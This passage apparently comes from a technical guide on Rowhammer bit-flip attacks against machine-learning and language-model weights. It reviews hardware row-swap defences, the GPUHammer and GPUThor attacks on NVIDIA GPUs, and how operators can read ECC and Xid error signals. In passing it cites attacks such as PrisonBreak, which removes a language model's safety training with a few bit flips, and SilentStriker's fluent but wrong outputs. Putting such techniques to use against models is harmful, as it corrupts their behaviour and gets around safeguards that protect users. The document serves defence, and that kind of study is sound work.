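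General designs should also suit language models. A server that generates 30 tokens per second for one user reads each weight about twice in 64 milliseconds, so its weight rows should stay far below even the 166-activation limit. When Saileshwar and colleagues simulated programs that used a lot of memory, the programs caused fewer than five swaps per window because they spread their accesses over many rows.

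### How much of a large model can a chip keep moving?

In a 32 GB memory with 32 banks and 8 KB rows, 14 GB of weights fill 1,835,008 rows. At 270 nanoseconds per swap, each bank can make about 237,000 swaps in a 64-millisecond refresh window. All 32 banks together could make about 7.6 million, enough to move every weight row four times.

That isn't enough, because a threshold of 4,800 requires each protected row to move every 216 microseconds. In that time, one bank can make

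$$\frac{4{,}800\times45\text{ ns}}{270\text{ ns}}=800\text{ swaps}.$$

| Time available for swaps | Rows protected in 32 banks | Share of the 14 GB |
|---|---|---|
| all of it | 25,600 | 1.4% |
| 10% | 2,560 | 0.14% |
| 1% | 256 | 0.014% |

If the chip spent all its time on swaps, it would have none left for reading the model's weights. If it spent 10% of its time on swaps, it could protect nearly all of an 8-bit ResNet-34, which needs about 2,700 rows, but only one row in 700 of the larger model. Zhou and colleagues give a similar upper limit for DNN-Defender of about 28,000 target bits at a threshold of 4,000, assuming each bit is in a different row.

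A GPU has more banks and smaller rows, which helps somewhat. At the A6000's threshold of about 12,300 activations, its roughly 384 banks could protect about 11% of the 2-kilobyte rows that hold the weights (790,000 of 7.3 million) if they could copy rows at the same speed. This would again leave no time for the model to run. No one has shown that GDDR6 chips can make such copies reliably.

Moving aggressor rows avoids this problem because the number of moves depends on how often the attacker activates rows, not on the size of the model. In Saileshwar and colleagues' design, at most 1,700 rows in a bank can reach 800 activations in one refresh window, whether the model is 14 megabytes or 14 gigabytes.

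### Would the attacker choose the same bits?

Since DNN-Defender can protect so few rows of a large model, it depends on a good ranking of the rows. Floating-point models probably don't have a short list of critical rows. Nearly half of the weights in Hong and colleagues' classifiers had a damaging bit, and an 8-kilobyte row holds 4,096 FP16 weights, so almost every row would need protection.

Ranking bits makes more sense for 8-bit models, where most single flips do little. But DNN-Defender ranks bits by how much flipping them increases the model's error on test images, and an attacker may have a different goal. *SilentStriker* (2025) describes an attack that makes a language model's answers wrong but fluent, so the errors resemble ordinary mistakes. *TFL* (2026) cites PrisonBreak, an attack that bypasses a language model's safety training with fewer than 25 flips. The bits that matter for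 these attacks may rank low on a list based on overall accuracy.

Some attackers don't use such a ranking. *Invisible Hands* (2025) describes an attack that steers language models without knowing their gradients, data or weights. The attack in *Bit-Flip Attacks on Quantized Neural Networks without Knowledge of Model Parameters* doesn't need to hit exact bits. A defender could make a separate list for each likely goal, but each added row would use some of the limited time for swaps.

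*LLWRA* (2025) attacks a language model without changing its weights. It flips a bit in the page number that a program uses to locate a block of weights, so the model reads a different block. Protecting only the ranked weight rows wouldn't prevent this. DRAM-Locker's threat model includes page tables, and its locks can protect any rows the user chooses. AQUA and the other general designs protect page tables the same way they protect other data.

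### Disturbance from the copies

Every row copy involves two activations, so a defence that copies rows constantly can cause disturbance of its own. In DNN-Defender, each swap opens the reserved row twice, once to read and once to write. Moving one target row every 216 microseconds takes 296 swaps in 64 milliseconds, or about 593 activations of the reserved row.

If a subarray has nine target rows and uses the same reserved row for all of them, that reserved row is activated about 5,300 times in total. This exceeds the threshold of 4,800, so bits in the neighbouring rows could flip even without an attacker. The chip could avoid this by alternating between several reserved rows or refreshing their neighbours, but both options add overhead.

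Counting activations may not capture the full effect of these copies, because they open two rows in an unusual sequence. *PuDHammer* (2025) studies the disturbance that operations inside real DRAM chips can cause. The simulations of DNN-Defender and DRAM-Locker measured how well their circuits and swaps worked, but not whether the copies flipped bits in neighbouring rows. Neither copying nor refreshing can repair a flip that has already happened.

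### Hardware and language models

DNN-Defender, DRAM-Locker and SHADOW need support inside the memory chip, and the first two also need new instructions. Zhou and colleagues estimate their designs add only 0.02% to the chip's area. They list no memory overhead for DNN-Defender, although it uses reserved rows and the system must track where each row has moved. Randomized Row-Swap and AQUA need changes only to the memory controller, but a server or GPU owner can't make those changes either.

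No one appears to have tested a row-moving defence on a language model. More recent work on protecting weights has taken other approaches. *Rotated Robustness* (2026) protects language models by rotating the values that pass between layers, without retraining the model. *EIM-TRNG* (2025) disguises a network's weights with random numbers generated by hammering memory.

Software can also rearrange a model without new memory chips. Northeastern University's *HammerDodger* page describes a 2023 defence that keeps shuffling a network's channels, the groups of values its layers process, so that the attacker's targets move. The defence also monitors the network's outputs for signs of damage. It doesn't need RowClone, but the software still has to move the weights or keep track of their changing order.

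A server short of memory may already move the weights of a mixture-of-experts language model at run time. These models use only some of their parts, called experts, for each input, so the server can load and unload experts as needed. *SilentStriker* notes that this makes it hard for an attacker to find a chosen weight and keep it corrupted. Reloading an expert from an undamaged copy would also remove any flips in it. But a server with enough memory can keep every expert loaded, and the parts of the model that every input uses stay in memory in either case.

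## What should an operator switch on and watch?

Row-moving defences and activation counters mostly need new hardware, so the owner of an existing machine has to rely on its settings, its error reports and control over who runs code on it. NVIDIA's advice in July 2025 was essentially to switch on one setting, ECC. Since August 2026 the company has treated ECC as one of several layers of defence.

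### How NVIDIA's advice changed

NVIDIA's July 2025 notice followed the GPUHammer attack. According to TechSpot's *Nvidia workstation GPUs fall to first-ever GDDR6 Rowhammer bit-flip attack*, NVIDIA advised turning on system-level ECC, the GPU's own error correction, on workstation and data-centre GPUs from the Volta generation to Blackwell. The Hacker News quotes NVIDIA as writing that the researchers had shown that ECC "mitigates the Rowhammer problem", which was true of the attacks known at the time.

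Lin and colleagues told NVIDIA and three large cloud companies about GPUThor in April 2026, and NVIDIA issued a second notice in August. OSG (2026), which coordinates shared computing for researchers, summarised the new advice for its members:

- Turn on ECC on every GPU that supports it.
- Turn on the host's IOMMU, and check that it really limits which host memory the GPU can reach.
- Use data-centre products where security matters most.
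- Monitor corrected and uncorrectable errors, unexpected GPU resets and row remapping.
- Review who shares each GPU and how well their work is separated.

OSG adds that ECC is not a complete defence by itself and that a driver update can't fully fix the problem.

NVIDIA says a properly configured IOMMU can "block or substantially limit" the route from the GPU to the host. In GPUThor, the silent triple flip gave the team root access even with the IOMMU on, which supports "limit" better than "block". The IOMMU also doesn't protect weights in the GPU's own memory.

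The Next Web's *GPUThor breaks the error correction Nvidia recommended against Rowhammer* reported that the GPUThor team would publish its attack code on 15 November 2026. It is unclear whether the team did so on schedule. By early December there seemed to be no public reports of attacks using the code and no newer advice from NVIDIA. Operators should assume that attackers have the code.

Some cloud customers can't turn on ECC, the first item on NVIDIA's list. The provider that Lin and colleagues used for three of their four cards left ECC off by default and didn't let customers change the setting. The team also lacked the permissions to find out who had made the memory chips. A single provider doesn't show how common the restriction is. Customers should check the ECC setting before they load a valuable model, and choose another type of machine if it is off.

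### What the error reports show

When ECC repairs a flip, the program continues and a counter goes up by one. Any user can read the counter with nvidia-smi, NVIDIA's monitoring tool. A reading took 178 milliseconds in the GPUThor tests, so an operator could check every few seconds. But the GPU doesn't report which bits it corrected, so the operator can't tell whether the errors lie in neighbouring rows, as they would after hammering.

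An uncorrectable error leaves more evidence. The driver writes an entry to the system log with an Xid number, NVIDIA's code for the type of error. Lin and colleagues could also read the error's location in the log. On the A6000, every program on the GPU stops and the card needs a reset.

The error also triggers row remapping. Each memory bank on the tested Ampere cards has eight spare rows. The GPU records the bad row in permanent storage on the card, and after the next reset it uses a spare row instead. NVIDIA (2023) lists three events that set a "row-remapping failure" flag:

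- an uncorrectable error in a bank that has already used its eight spares
- an uncorrectable error in a row that the GPU has already remapped
- a total of 512 remappings across the card

If NVIDIA's diagnostic tool confirms the flag, the card qualifies for replacement. Hammering set the flag on the A6000 within 18 hours, at the ninth uncorrectable error in one bank. Lin and colleagues point out that a dishonest owner could hammer a card to get a free replacement.

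The table combines codes from NVIDIA (2023) and NVIDIA's *XID Errors* with a reasonable response to each.

| Signal | Meaning | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Corrected-error count rises | ECC made what looked like a single-bit repair | compare with the card's usual rate |
| Xid 48 | uncorrectable double-bit error | stop new work and investigate |
| Xid 63 | the GPU recorded a row for remapping | reset the GPU so that the remapping takes effect |
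| Xid 64 | the GPU failed to record the row | take the card out of service and test it |
| Xid 94 | contained error, affecting one application | restart that application and check who else was using the GPU |
| Xid 95 | uncontained error | reset the GPU at once |
| Row-remapping failure flag | the GPU could not replace a bad row | retire the card |

NVIDIA's *Analyzing Xid Errors with the Xid Catalog* has a fuller list, with separate recommendations for customers who rent a GPU and can't reset it themselves.

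### When is an error suspicious?

Uncorrectable errors are rare without an attacker. *Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems* (2025), a field study of A100 and H100 accelerators, found an average of 8.5 million hours between them for each gigabyte of H100 memory. For a card with 80 GB, that is

$$\frac{8{,}500{,}000}{80}\approx 106{,}000\text{ hours},$$

or about 12 years. A fleet of 1,000 such cards would have one every four or five days, so a single error somewhere in a large fleet is routine. GPUThor caused about one an hour on a single A6000. The natural rate for GDDR6 may differ from the H100's, but several uncorrectable errors on one card in a day should raise an alarm in either case. A failing chip can also cause repeated errors, and it too needs to come out of service.

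Corrected errors give an earlier warning, but Lin and colleagues found that the counter becomes unreliable after a few thousand errors and then almost stops rising. GPUThor's best rate on the A6000 with ECC off was about 1,500 flips an hour. Even if hammering is several times slower with ECC on, an attack could cause that many errors within a day. The alarm should therefore respond to a sudden rise, and the operator should not assume that an attack has ended because a high count has stopped changing. The operator should also save the readings on another machine.

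Silent corruption is harder to spot. The GPU counts a miscorrected triple flip as one corrected error, so The Next Web isn't quite right that it leaves no trace. But it looks the same as a harmless repair and doesn't trigger remapping.

An operator needs to watch corrected errors as well, because a careful attacker can avoid the more obvious alarms. Lin and colleagues designed their four-day search for usable cells to cause no uncorrectable errors, so resets and remappings would have given no warning during it. Facebook Research's *row_remap*, which automatically checks for pending or failed remappings, is useful for finding faulty cards but would probably miss such a search.

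Anyone with administrator rights on the machine can also tamper with the remapping record. GPUThor rewrote the card's permanent storage between tests to avoid using up its spare rows. A provider that rents out whole machines therefore can't fully trust the record when a customer returns a machine.

### Error containment

Data-centre accelerators such as the A100 and H100 can often keep running after an uncorrectable error. According to NVIDIA's *Response to Uncorrectable Contained ECC Errors*, the driver ends the affected application and marks the damaged memory page as unusable, while other programs continue. At the next reset, the GPU replaces the bad row with a spare and the page becomes available again. If customers share the card through MIG, which divides it into separate instances, a further flag signals that the operator should let the other instances finish and then reset the GPU.

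Containment limits an attacker's ability to crash every program on a GPU. However, it ends the program that encounters the bad data, which in a hammering attack is probably the victim's. The attacker's program may keep running, so an operator who looks only at the process number in the log could investigate the wrong customer.

Error recovery also fails sometimes. An earlier version of the field study reports that recovery features on Ampere GPUs reduced the effect of double-bit errors on applications 70.6% of the time. One uncontained error lasted 17 days because no monitoring system prompted a reset.

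The A6000 and the other cards built on the same family of chips have row remapping but not containment. These cards include the A10, a data-centre card with GDDR6. Following NVIDIA's advice to use data-centre products therefore doesn't guarantee containment, and a buyer should check the particular model.

### After an alarm

The operator should first copy the counters and logs and record who was using the GPU, because a reset can clear some of this information. The operator should also send no new work to that GPU. In clusters managed by Kubernetes, a common system for scheduling programs, NVIDIA's driver can steer new work away from a faulty GPU. But Kubernetes' *GPU health checking* describes this as an early-stage feature that is off by default, and the feature doesn't work with some of the driver's GPU-sharing options.

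Next, the operator should suspend the suspected customer's jobs. Moving them to another card of the same model would only give an attacker a new target.

The operator should reload the weights even if the model still seems to work, because a small loss of accuracy is easy to miss. After an isolated hardware fault, the operator can reload them from the local disk. If an attacker may have gained root access, the operator should reinstall the host, fetch the weights from another machine that the attacker couldn't reach, and compare them with a checksum stored elsewhere.

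Operators should quickly retire a card with the failure flag, because once a bank has no spares left, its uncorrectable errors survive resets and an attacker can target the same weak cells again. It is harder to decide what to do with a card that has errors but no flag. If hammering caused the errors, a new card of the same model may be just as vulnerable, so replacing the old one may achieve little. Reserving the old card for trusted users makes more sense.

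### A shared GDDR6 workstation GPU

If several customers use an A6000 in turn, the provider can turn on ECC and the IOMMU, monitor errors and restrict who may run GPU programs. The card has neither error containment nor MIG, and the owner can't change its refresh rate.

ECC and monitoring are much more useful together than apart. ECC lengthened the GPUThor attack from about a minute to four days, and the longer search caused corrected errors along the way. An operator who monitors the corrected-error counter can notice them in time to remove the attacker, but without that monitoring, ECC only delays the attack.

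Even with all these defences switched on, an attacker can crash the card about once an hour, and a triple flip could still give control of the GPU and the host. Lin and colleagues therefore advise against sharing a GPU between customers, according to The Hacker News. An unshared GPU is the measure to insist on for a valuable model on one of these cards.

OSG tells its members to start with shared machines, GDDR6 cards and systems where users can run any GPU program. Its pool has included the A10 and the RTX 2080 Ti, which both use GDDR6. NVIDIA lists neither card as confirmed vulnerable, so operators can use memory type to decide what to check first, but not as proof of a weakness.

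### A single-tenant HBM server

A company that runs its model alone on H100s is in a much better position because ECC has almost no overhead, containment keeps most errors from spreading, and no other customer can run code on the GPU. No published attack has flipped bits in the HBM of a working accelerator.

A single tenant may still run untrusted code. The Next Web points out that downloaded models, software packages and AI agents in sandboxes may all run on the same card. The company should keep such code off the GPUs that hold its important weights, and turn on the IOMMU in case some runs there anyway.

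The remaining risk is that someone finds a way to cause several flips at once. Lin and colleagues note that the A100 and later server GPUs still rely on SECDED-level protection, so a silent triple flip would be as useful to an attacker on those GPUs as on the A6000. The Next Web repeats a report that the attack can still work on the A100, but no one has produced the necessary flips on that card.

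According to NVIDIA's *RMA Policy*, Blackwell GPUs also replace a whole HBM channel, if they have a spare, on the third remapping attempt in one bank. This would slow an attack that relies on uncorrectable errors, though Lin and colleagues don't expect it to prevent such an attack. For now, ordinary hardware faults are more likely than attacks to damage weights on these servers, and the same monitoring catches many of these faults.

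### CPU inference on DDR5

On a CPU server, the operator should choose memory protected by ECC in the controller as well as on the die, and install BIOS updates that address Rowhammer. If the BIOS allows it, the operator can also triple the refresh rate, which stopped the Phoenix attack in tests but slows programs. Customers who rent the server usually can't make these changes. An IOMMU restricts devices such as GPUs, so it doesn't stop a program on the CPU from hammering memory.

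File permissions matter more when a model runs on a CPU than on a GPU. The DeepHammer attack relied on a read-only mapping of the victim's weight file, so other users should not be able to read that file. Running untrusted programs on a different physical server is safer still, because an attacker who can corrupt the page tables can bypass file permissions.

Monitoring is weaker than on a GPU with ECC. On-die ECC corrects single flips without reporting them to the memory controller, and the chip's own error summary may arrive only once a day. A log with no errors is therefore weak evidence that no one is hammering the memory.

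Restarting only the model server may not repair damaged weights, because the new process may read the same damaged page from the page cache. The operator should clear the cached file or restart the whole machine, then check the weights against a trusted checksum.

An attacker who can run code on the server may still be able to take it over. Phoenix did this on a desktop, but no one has shown it on a DDR5 server with ECC in its memory controller.
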